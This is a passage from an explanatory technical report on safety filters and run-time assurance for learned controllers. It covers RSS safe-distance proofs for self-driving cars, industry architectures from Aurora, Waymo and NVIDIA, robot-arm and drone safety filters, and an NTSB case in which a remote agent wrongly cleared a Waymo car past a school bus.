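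One car follows another, both at 20 meters per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 meters per second squared during that time, while the front car brakes at 8. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 meters before it starts to brake, and its speed reaches 21.5 meters per second. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, it needs another 57.8 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters, so the minimum safe distance is $10.4 + 57.8 - 25 = 43.2$ meters. If the rear car brakes at 6 instead, its braking distance falls to 38.5 meters and the minimum safe distance to 23.9 meters.

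The table also shows how many cars could use a lane each hour if they were all 5 meters long and drove at 20 meters per second with exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumed braking, rear car | Assumed braking, front car | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,490 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,490 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 68.2 m | 980 |

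The proof is equally valid for every row. A car following at 30 meters obeys the rule in the first row and breaks it in the other three. Engineers who choose the first row promise that the car can always brake at 6 meters per second squared. If worn brakes deliver only 4, the car can hit the stopped vehicle ahead at 12.4 meters per second (45 kilometers per hour). A car that keeps the 43.2 meters in the second row can hit the vehicle ahead at about 6 meters per second if that vehicle brakes at 10 meters per second squared instead of 8.

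### Responding to danger

When the gap drops below the minimum, the rear car may do anything during the response time except accelerate at more than $a$. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

We can prove by induction that this prevents a rear-end crash. The cars start at a safe distance, and they can't collide without first passing through an unsafe one. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the response to work. The response therefore ends with a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and the same argument applies from there.

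A self-driving car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. Suppose the car must brake at 4 meters per second squared for the vehicle ahead but could accelerate gently under the limit for a vehicle at a junction. It brakes at 4, which satisfies both limits. This works because the rules for following another vehicle never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if drivers also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, a car could have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

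Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car alongside a truck drifts toward it, the lengthwise distance was already unsafe and the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the car must stop moving sideways. If the car keeps drifting, the fifth rule requires the truck to brake or move away, provided the truck can still meet its obligations to everyone else.

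Traffic lights determine priority, but a car with a green light must still brake for another car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance to stop.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies these definitions to the US road-safety regulator's list of 37 situations that precede about 99% of light-vehicle crashes. It leaves out situations with only one road user, such as vehicle failures, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects. For the rest, it works out who would be to blame and argues that people would reach the same verdict. The paper uses this to argue that the definitions are reasonable, but it does not test how often a car that follows them would crash.

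### Caution and traffic flow

Worst-case assumptions lead to large gaps. *ScenePilot* describes the RSS distances as deliberately conservative, which it considers desirable for safety guarantees but unhelpful for generating difficult test scenarios, its own purpose. This conservatism is a more serious problem when road conditions vary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates the minimum gap between two cars traveling at 25 meters per second under different assumptions about their brakes and the road surface. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, where 1 g is 9.8 meters per second squared, and the front car at no more than 1 g, the minimum gap is 40.5 meters. If the rear car may be on ice, braking at as little as 0.05 g, while the front car has good grip and can brake harder than 1 g, the gap grows to 727 meters.

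No single gap works in all conditions, because no one would accept 727 meters on a dry summer day and 40 meters isn't guaranteed to be safe on ice. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as "dry, flat highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" and "hill with patches of ice". Engineers prove a safe distance for each region, and the car changes its gap as it moves from one region to another. It can also switch in advance, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow to a very low speed when a ball rolls into the street.

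The proof then no longer has to cover both ice and dry road with one number, but it applies only if the car has selected the right region. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere. They argue that it still helps to separate the safe distance from the choice of region, because engineers can prove the distance for each region, test it on a track, and treat the choice of region as a matter of probability. They leave the mathematics of that choice to later work. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the research.

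Larger gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. In the table above, assuming weaker brakes on the rear car lowers lane capacity by 40%. Real traffic is less uniform, but regulators face the same trade-off. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, observe that international rules for automated driving focus on safety and give little consideration to efficiency, even though they inevitably affect traffic. One example they give is a United Nations regulation that sets a critical distance for automated lane changes.

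Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a driver-assistance system that brakes preventively in dangerous situations, whereas ordinary emergency braking starts only when a crash is close. The system is meant to reduce serious injuries substantially without slowing traffic in general.

Engineers can also shorten the gap without weakening the guarantee. The standard formula assumes the rear car accelerates as hard as it can during the response time, even though the car's own computer controls its acceleration. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, replace that maximum with the car's actual acceleration and prove that the shorter distance is safe. At a steady 20 meters per second, the car then needs a gap of 35 meters instead of 43.2. The car can also adjust its speed gradually as the gap closes, whereas the standard rule allows any acceleration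 until the gap becomes unsafe and then requires braking.

### Assumptions about other people

Whether even a generous gap is safe depends on what other road users do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car with a green light assume that a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, they do not hold the car responsible. They argue that human drivers make such assumptions too, since driving would be impossible otherwise, and that regulators should decide which ones are reasonable.

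A hidden pedestrian is a harder case. Mobileye considers a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 kilometers per hour. The self-driving car's camera may not detect the child until the child is only 0.3 meters ahead, measured along the road. To be certain of stopping in time, the self-driving car would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than 1 meter per second, even from 5 meters to the side. Mobileye calls this too defensive.

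RSS therefore requires instead that the car not drive unreasonably fast for the road and the conditions. Once the child is visible, the car must not accelerate, and it must brake after its response time. If the car still hits the child, it is not at fault as long as its average speed between the child becoming visible and the impact was lower than the child's.

A car that meets these conditions can still injure a child, although probably at a low speed. The guarantee has changed from no collisions to no collisions in which the car is at fault under the definition. This is useful for settling liability, but a parent judging whether the street is safe needs to know about all collisions, whoever is at fault.

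Hasuo also sees value in RSS when other drivers break the rules, because it can help identify who was at fault. But a clear rule for blame doesn't by itself make human drivers more likely to follow the rules, so the theorem that there will be no crashes still applies only if everyone complies.

### Checking the proof itself

The condition that the front car brakes harder than the rear car is easy to overlook. Koopman and colleagues found that without it, the formula can approve a gap that leads to a crash. Suppose a car at 20 meters per second with strong brakes (8 meters per second squared) approaches a loaded truck at 10 meters per second with weak ones (2 meters per second squared). Both need 25 meters to stop. If the car reacts instantly, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, yet a car right behind the truck and moving twice as fast would hit it at once. It actually needs a gap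 of

$$\frac{(20-10)^2}{2\,(8-2)} \approx 8.3 \text{ meters}.$$

This problem arises when engineers try to shorten the gap by using a particular truck's weaker brakes in the formula. They can avoid it by assuming that every vehicle ahead might brake hard. For cases where they use the weaker brakes, Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation that finds the smallest gap while both vehicles are still moving.

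Crisafulli and colleagues checked the original theorem with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They found that the published proof was faulty even under its own assumptions. It ruled out a collision between two braking cars during a time interval if the front car was ahead at both the start and the end, but their paths can cross in between. The conclusion was still correct, and they proved it in 700 lines using a stronger invariant, that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances. Extending the result to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more lines, but sideways motion required 64 cases.

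Checking the new proof removes errors in its reasoning, but the proof still assumes that sensors are perfect, that the car never mistakes one kind of road user for another, and that all cars follow the same strategy.

### A rule layer over a planner

Proving directly that a learned planner always obeys RSS would be very difficult, according to Hasuo, because the planner is a complicated mixture of optimization and machine learning, and because the rules have to cover every driving scenario, each with its own proof.

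Hasuo suggests using RSS in the Simplex architecture described earlier. The safe-distance condition determines when to switch between the learned planner and the backup controller, and the backup carries out the proper response. Engineers then don't have to verify the planner, and an incomplete list of rules is still useful. If they have proved the rule for following a car but not the one for a roundabout, the car has a guarantee on the highway and relies on the planner in the roundabout.

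A check on a planner's output doesn't always provide a hard safety guarantee. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one, and a shared verifier rejects any proposal from either that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. The system then tries the next-best proposal. Previously, each planner had its own check, which worked only below 5 meters per second and responded by braking at 4.05 meters per second squared.

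At 5 meters per second, a car that brakes at this rate stops in 1.2 seconds, so two seconds of warning is enough. At 20 meters per second, it needs 49 meters to stop but covers only 40 meters in two seconds, so a stationary obstacle might not trigger the check until the car was too close to stop. The verifier may well prevent crashes at that speed, for example by choosing a plan that swerves, but its two-second horizon alone isn't enough to prove that it will. According to *Mosaic*, engineers could strengthen the check for a production vehicle without changing the rest of the system.

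### Aurora, Waymo and NVIDIA

Three companies have described how they combine rules with learned driving.

Aurora builds rules into the process of choosing a maneuver. Many times a second, one part of the system proposes a range of maneuvers, and another part ranks them with a score learned from expert drivers. Bagnell explains that the first part proposes only paths that a truck can physically drive. Aurora enforces more complex requirements during ranking, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Bagnell says Aurora divides the work this way because generative models have trouble satisfying complex constraints, as when image generators draw hands with the wrong number of fingers.

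Aurora calls its rules invariants, partly in the sense used in safety proofs, but Bagnell's post doesn't include a proof. It also leaves open whether Aurora discards a maneuver that breaks an invariant or only gives it a very bad score. If it only gives a bad score, other parts of the score could in principle outweigh the rule, as with the penalties discussed earlier. Discarding every such maneuver would require a fallback for when no proposal complies.

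Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, checks the learned planner's output. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large "foundation model" that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the scene, predicts what other road users will do, and generates paths for the car. A smaller version runs in the car, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies each path the smaller model generates.

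The layer is separate from the path generator but uses the foundation model's output, which includes explicit objects, road features and signals for validating paths. Waymo presents this as an advantage because a checker can use an object labeled "cyclist" much more easily than a neural network's internal numbers. The foundation model can also help with hazards that a geometric check would miss. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, the model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear.

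NVIDIA supplies the software for a driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it planned to bring to US roads by the end of 2026. The software runs two complete systems side by side. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model, which maps sensor data directly to driving decisions, handles the core driving, while a "classical" stack with its own perception and planning adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified. The system is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

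| | Aurora | Waymo | NVIDIA in the CLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules enforce | Drivable paths, stopping at red lights, staying on the roadway, causing no new collision | Safety and correctness of paths; no list of rules | Operation within set safety limits; no list of rules |
| Where the check sits | Inside the proposal and ranking steps | After the generative model | In a parallel stack |
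| Inputs shared with the learned part | Internal predictions, such as where the roadway is | Objects and validation signals from the same foundation model | Separate perception software; may share sensors |
| What the company has published | Examples of rules and the method of learning | The architecture and crash statistics | The architecture and a statement of certification |
| Human driver | None needed | None needed | Must supervise |

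A checker can't correct an error in an input it shares with the planner. If a detector misses a red light, the planner will drive on, and a checker that uses the same detector won't stop it. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) names this as an open problem for validators that judge the meaning of a scene, since they could misread it too. NVIDIA's arrangement offers the most independence of the three in principle, but low sun could blind both of its stacks if they use the same camera. The stacks can also interpret a scene differently when nothing is wrong. If the safety stack brakes for a cloud of steam that the other has correctly identified, it creates a hazard for the car behind.

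### Rules in code and properties with proofs

Aurora's code explicitly instructs the truck to stop at red lights, which is stronger than relying on the truck to have learned this from examples. The instruction can still fail if a programmer made a mistake, if another instruction overrides it, or if the rule omits a case such as a flashing signal. A proof would have to show that no sequence of planner proposals and sensor readings allowed by the environment model leads the truck across the line on red.

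RSS has a proof of this kind for its formulas, and Isabelle has checked parts of it. The proof covers a mathematical model of cars on a road. To extend it to a real car, engineers would also have to verify the program that computes the distance, its connection to the brakes, and the brakes themselves. In the accounts above, none of the three companies gives a proof for any of its rules.

The safety claims of Aurora, Waymo and NVIDIA can sound like formal guarantees, but the support described here does not prove that a rule will hold whatever the learned planner proposes. Urmson calls Aurora's approach "Verifiable AI", meaning that explicit rules make it possible to verify the system's behavior and explain it to regulators. Waymo describes its safety as "proven, not just promised" and supports this with simulation, testing and crash data. NVIDIA's certification indicates that someone assessed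 the software against a standard. All of these can be good evidence, and careful testing may be more useful to a passenger than a theorem with doubtful assumptions.

### What the crash record measures

Waymo has published crash figures for 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, through June 2026. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any injury, a difference of 841 injury crashes.

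The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, chance has a large effect. Waymo's true average over that distance could be almost nine, which would still be an 85% reduction. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it is based on about 185 actual crashes, compared with roughly 1,026 expected.

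These results apply to the places where the cars drive, which analysts have noted are limited to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). At 30 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 9 million hours, less than 1% of the billion hours of test driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider necessary. Waymo also updates its software as it learns from its driving, so many versions of the system drove these miles.

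The statistics count crashes regardless of fault, whereas RSS is meant to prevent only those the car is to blame for. A taxi that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light adds to the count, although it broke no rule. For passengers, the total is arguably more useful than a count of at-fault crashes, because they can be hurt whoever is to blame. But it omits dangerous behavior that happened to injure nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus, and disruption such as cars blocking streets during a blackout (later sections discuss both).

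The record also can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways: they are never drunk or tired, and they have sensors facing in every direction, detailed maps, and a planner trained on a vast amount of driving. The same crash rate could come from an excellent planner that the validation layer almost never corrects, or from a mediocre one that it corrects every few miles.

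Researchers can measure the effect of the rules in simulation by running the same planner with and without them. Doing this on public roads would be irresponsible because it would require switching off the safety layer in some vehicles. *Mosaic* uses simulation to isolate the effect of its shared verifier, and *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites work in which a ranked catalog of rules substantially reduced violations in simulated driving.

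A company could instead record every path that its checker rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. The number of rejections would show how often the learned planner needs correcting, as the number of takeovers did for the simulated rover described earlier. The simulations would estimate how many crashes were avoided, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how realistically the simulator predicts other drivers' reactions.

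## Robots: arms near people, camera-guided handling and aircraft

Robot laboratories can run the same learned policy with its safety layer on and off, a comparison that can't be made on public roads. The safety layer's guarantees depend on what engineers can describe mathematically. A short formula gives the distance an industrial arm needs to stop, and a few equations of motion are enough to plan a drone's escape maneuver, but nobody has an equation for when an open bag of candy will spill.

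### The distance between a person and an arm

Factories usually keep people away from moving robot arms with barriers such as light curtains, which stop the arm when someone crosses them. Where people and arms share a space, one alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The current international standard for robot installations, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a binding annex on the distance this requires. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the annex's formulas to a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The standard's 2011 edition listed the method but did not explain how to carry it out.

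Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the required distance as a sum:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can walk before the arm has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 meters per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a meter.

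*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example. An arm moving at 1 meter per second reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs 0.7 seconds to stop. With 0.33 meters for reach and measurement errors, the distance is

$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} + 0.33 = 1.90 \text{ meters}.$$

The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. If braking weakens to 1.2 meters per second squared, the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer and the measurement error grows by 0.1 meters, the distance rises to 2.86 meters, mostly because of the weaker braking. An arm 2 meters from a person satisfies the original calculation but is 0.86 meters too close under the new conditions. Heat, wear or a heavy load can weaken a robot's braking, so engineers have to choose a braking value that still holds in the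 worst conditions the robot will face.

The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner with two zones. The arm runs at full speed when both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops whenever someone enters the inner one, which interrupts production.

The usual speed rule can slow an arm considerably when someone works close to it all day. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 meters per second squared and a minimum distance of 0.25 meters. Under the rule, the arm may move toward a person at 1.4 meters per second from 2 meters away and at 0.56 from 1 meter away, but it must stand still when the person is within half a meter. In a simulation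 of just over four hours that used recorded human movements, an arm following this rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task.

Parma and colleagues replaced the rule with a barrier function that uses the person's measured motion to predict how close the person and the arm will get. Their simplest version also let the arm swerve. The arm completed 994 laps, but it strayed far enough from its path that it might have hit other equipment in a real factory. A second version kept the arm near its path and cut the average path error by 63%.

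Both versions assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm stops, and they rely on the 0.25-meter minimum distance to cover any error. With these settings, an arm moving at 1 meter per second takes 0.55 seconds to stop. In that time, someone who was standing still could step more than 0.25 meters toward it. The standard rule keeps the arm slow partly because it allows for that step.

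### A learned policy with a verified stop

None of these calculations depends on how the arm chooses its movements, so they can also limit a learned policy. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built filters that verify many times a second that the arm can still stop in time.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, tested the idea in simulation. The learned policy chose a new target five times a second, and the filter ran 250 times a second. At each check, the filter plans a short piece of the intended movement followed by a complete stop along the same path. It then computes all the space the arm will sweep through and all the space the person could occupy until the arm has stopped, assuming the person has a maximum speed. If the two don't overlap at any moment, the arm carries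 out the intended piece. Otherwise, it carries out the stop verified at the previous check. As with the stored escape plans described earlier, safety follows by induction from a safe start, here a stationary arm.

The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. It reached its target about 65% of the time either way. About 10% of the filtered episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm. The proof allows this because it guarantees only that the arm will be still before anyone touches it. In a harder task, where the person blocked the shortest path, only the filtered policy learned to go around them.

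Some jobs need contact, such as taking an object from someone's hand. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, let the arm keep moving if its kinetic energy at contact would be too low to injure the person. The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp a body part against something, since a hand that can move away tolerates much more force. In later tests, the group's limits for a hand were 0.265 joules if it was free and 0.014 joules if the arm might clamp it. For a robot part with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these correspond to

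$$v = \sqrt{2E/m} \approx 0.36 \text{ and } 0.08 \text{ meters per second}.$$

The proof assumes that the person moves no faster than a stated speed and that the sensors locate them with bounded error and delay. Thumm and colleagues meet the second condition with a motion-tracking system, which is easier to set up in a laboratory than in a warehouse.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) used a real robot arm and policies that imitate human demonstrations. Most were diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. Another was SmolVLA, a model that takes both images and language as input. Each policy ran 30 times per task with the filter and 30 times without it.

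| Task | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Time in an unsafe state without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks while a person takes some away | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking blocks from a moving hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork of food into a mouth | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The filtered arm never violated its limits. "Unsafe" means that the person could have reached the arm while it had too much energy, so the unfiltered arm didn't necessarily hit anyone. Success counts changed by at most one run out of 30. For the counted feeding runs, Römer and colleagues used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. They fed a real person only as a demonstration.

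The filter reduces performance so little because it slows the arm without changing its path. The policies receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give them unfamiliar inputs. A barrier-function filter that steered the arm around the person succeeded in only 43% of sorting runs, compared with 80%. It pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover. Swerving greatly increased output in Parma and colleagues' simulation, but their arm followed a programmed path that it could always rejoin.

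The loss was larger in simulation. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 91% of runs when it controlled the position of the arm's hand directly. The filter requires joint movements, and converting the commands lowered success to 70% even with the filter off. Turning the filter on made almost no further difference, so the loss came almost entirely from the conversion rather than the braking.

A bolted-down arm is harmless once it stops, but a walking humanoid has to keep its balance while stopping. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that the humanoid's stopping time depends on an uncertified balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper therefore bases the safe distance on the longest stop measured in tests and does not call it certified. The part of the system that was supposed to be independent of learning now depends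 on a learned balancing policy.

### Handling objects from camera images

"Don't spill the bag" is a safety property in the formal sense, but the bag bends, the candies shift inside it, and the cameras show only part of it. Engineers can't write down the bag's state or its equations of motion, so they can't derive a stopping distance or a barrier function.

A latent safety filter learns these things from recordings. One neural network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and another predicts how the latent state changes after each action. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a third network learns a margin that is negative for spills and positive otherwise. Reinforcement learning then estimates $Q(z,a)$, the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it takes action $a$ and then does its best to avoid a spill. It also produces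 a backup policy that tries to keep $Q$ high.

The simplest filter works like Simplex. It accepts the task policy's action if $Q(z,a)$ is at least a small threshold $\epsilon$, and otherwise hands control to the backup. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced this switch with a smoother filter called LatentCBF. It looks for the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

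$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{backup}}) - \epsilon\big) ,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.85 and the backup's action has a value of 0.65. LatentCBF then requires a value of at least 0.56. A steep lift with a value of 0.30 would pass the switching filter, which would step in only when a spill was close. LatentCBF changes the lift immediately, while a small correction may still be enough.

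Smooth filtering requires estimates that distinguish a slightly risky action from a safe one. A margin trained only on yes-or-no labels jumps at the boundary between safe and unsafe, so almost every action looks equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually, without any new labels. They also found that value estimates trained only on the backup's cautious movements were unreliable for the task policy's movements, so they trained on an equal mixture of both.

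In the main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers had deliberately trained its diffusion policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran each version 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
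| LatentCBF without the smoothing penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled instead of spilling, so it finished no more lifts than before. LatentCBF guided the arm to a safer grip. From the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, the robot lifted the bag every time with LatentCBF and in 10% of runs with the switching filter. LatentCBF's success rate was 40% from a position where the policy wavered between different grips. There, its corrections sometimes led the arm into situations that the policy had not learned to handle. Römer and colleagues found the same weakness in filters that change an arm's path.

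The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe. A barrier-function proof needs known equations of motion. This system instead uses neural networks to estimate the state, predict the motion and define the safe set, and nobody has bounded their errors. If the image network gives a firmly held bag and a slipping one nearly the same latent state, the filter can approve a lift that spills. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned components rule out formal guarantees. They prove a theorem about how smooth the value estimate can be, but it doesn't bound the chance of a spill.

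The evidence for safety is therefore the absence of spills in 60 runs, which means the true rate could still be about 5%. Other tests of the method show that such failures are possible. In a simulation of a car steering between obstacles, the filters trained without the smoothing penalty let the car collide in 3% of runs. In another test with the bag, a version trained without the mixture of movements spilled it in 20% of trials.

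### Aircraft

Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft moves, but they can't rely on stopping as the backup. In aviation, Simplex and similar arrangements are usually called run-time assurance. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems, or drones), Slagel, White and colleagues proved a general safety rule for run-time assurance at NASA's Langley Research Center, using a program that checks each step of the proof.

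The rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so that controller can be a neural network. Engineers have to show that the drone starts in a safe state, that it stays safe between checks while the untrusted controller flies, and that it is still in a state the backup can handle whenever a check fails. They also have to prove that the backup keeps the drone safe from every such state. The rule then guarantees safety for the whole flight.

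In one of their examples, a drone meets another flying straight toward it and has to keep at least a distance $D$ away, either ahead or to the side. The backup moves the drone sideways. Suppose $D$ is 50 meters, both drones fly at up to 20 meters per second, and the backup can accelerate sideways at 4 meters per second squared. Moving 50 meters aside takes $\sqrt{2 \times 50/4} = 5$ seconds, during which the drones approach each other at up to 40 meters per second. If the monitor runs every half second, the backup has to take over at a distance of

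$$50 + 40 \times (5 + 0.5) = 270 \text{ meters}.$$

Checking less often makes this distance longer. In another example, where one drone follows another, trying to prove safety showed that the time between checks had to stay within a limit. In a third, a fixed-wing aircraft stays inside its assigned airspace because it is made to turn back when it enters a warning zone around the edge.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance applies the same principle to terrain. A computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, compares that path with a terrain map, and takes over when waiting any longer would leave too little room. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 meters per second, and recovers by pulling up with an acceleration of 40 meters per second squared. The pull-up follows a circle with a radius of $200^2/40 = 1{,}000$ meters and loses $1{,}000 \times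 (1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 134$ meters of height. If leveling the wings first takes a second, the aircraft loses another 100 meters. The computer therefore has to act at least 234 meters above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map. In a 60-degree dive, the height needed before adding the margin is 673 meters. A smaller margin lets the pilot or learned controller fly lower, but makes it more likely that an error in the map will cause a crash.

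The drone examples are mathematical models. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many difficulties of putting run-time assurance into an industrial system, and they report no test flights. Real flight can expose effects that a model omits, as happened in the F-16 tests described earlier. Those tests used a human pilot, so they do not show how a neural network would fly with a safety filter.

### What is proved and what is tested

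| | Arm near a person | Open bag | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No contact while the arm moves, or only low-energy contact | No spill | Distance from other aircraft, or staying in assigned airspace |
| What is learned | The movements that complete the task | The movements, the model of the bag and the filter | Potentially the whole flight controller |
| What is proved | The arm can always stop or slow down in time | Nothing about spills | The backup always takes over in time |
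| What the proof assumes | Limits on the person's speed and on sensor error and delay | No such proof | Limits on speed and the time between checks, and simple motion |
| Tests with the filter on | 120 runs on a real arm, no violations | 60 lifts, no spills | None in flight |
| Measured cost | Almost no change in task success | 20% of lifts stalled | Not measured |

The test records for the arm and the bag look similar but support different conclusions. If the filtered arm ever hits someone while moving too fast, either one of the proof's assumptions was false or the software failed to carry out the verified plan. Engineers can check those assumptions in advance, for example by measuring the person tracker's delay, but they have no comparable list to check for the bag.

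If a company replaces the learned policy, the arm's guarantee still holds because its proof does not depend on the old policy. LatentCBF, however, learned its value estimates partly from the old policy's movements, and those estimates may be poor for the actions a new policy chooses. The 60 lifts without a spill would then provide little evidence about the new system, and the engineers would have to repeat the tests.

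## When the facts given to the safety rule are wrong

A safety filter can enforce its rule perfectly and still let a vehicle break it if one of the facts it is given is wrong. The error may come from a detector or, in some cases, from a person.

Take the rule "never pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out". Suppose engineers have proved that the filter always stops the car when the detector reports such a bus. If the detector misses one bus in every 1,000 encounters, a fleet that meets 10,000 of them will illegally pass about

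$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10 .$$

The chance that the fleet gets through all 10,000 encounters without a violation is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A better filter or a stronger proof would not change either number.

The error rate that matters is per encounter, not per camera image. A car might take 30 images as it approaches a bus. If the detector missed the bus in 10% of images at random, it would almost never miss it in all 30. But errors in consecutive images usually share a cause, such as low sun or a truck blocking the view, so a detector that misses the bus in one image will probably miss it in the next.

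### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which a person supplied the wrong fact. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin, Texas, with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

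A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

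The Waymo car stopped correctly and moved only after the agent gave it the wrong answer. A formally proved filter would have let the car move too if it relied on the agent's answer. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has indicated that a formally verified layer enforces the school-bus rule, so the case shows a bad input, not a failed proof. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the agent answered "No".

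Remote staff can add a lot to the error rate even if cars rarely consult them. Suppose cars consult them on one bus in 20, and the staff wrongly clear the car to go in one of every 50 of those cases. The staff then cause another 10 violations per 10,000 buses, as many as the detector in the earlier calculation.

### The recall

The Austin incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing a fix for a different fault with the same result. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had begun investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus and passed close to students getting off. The regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

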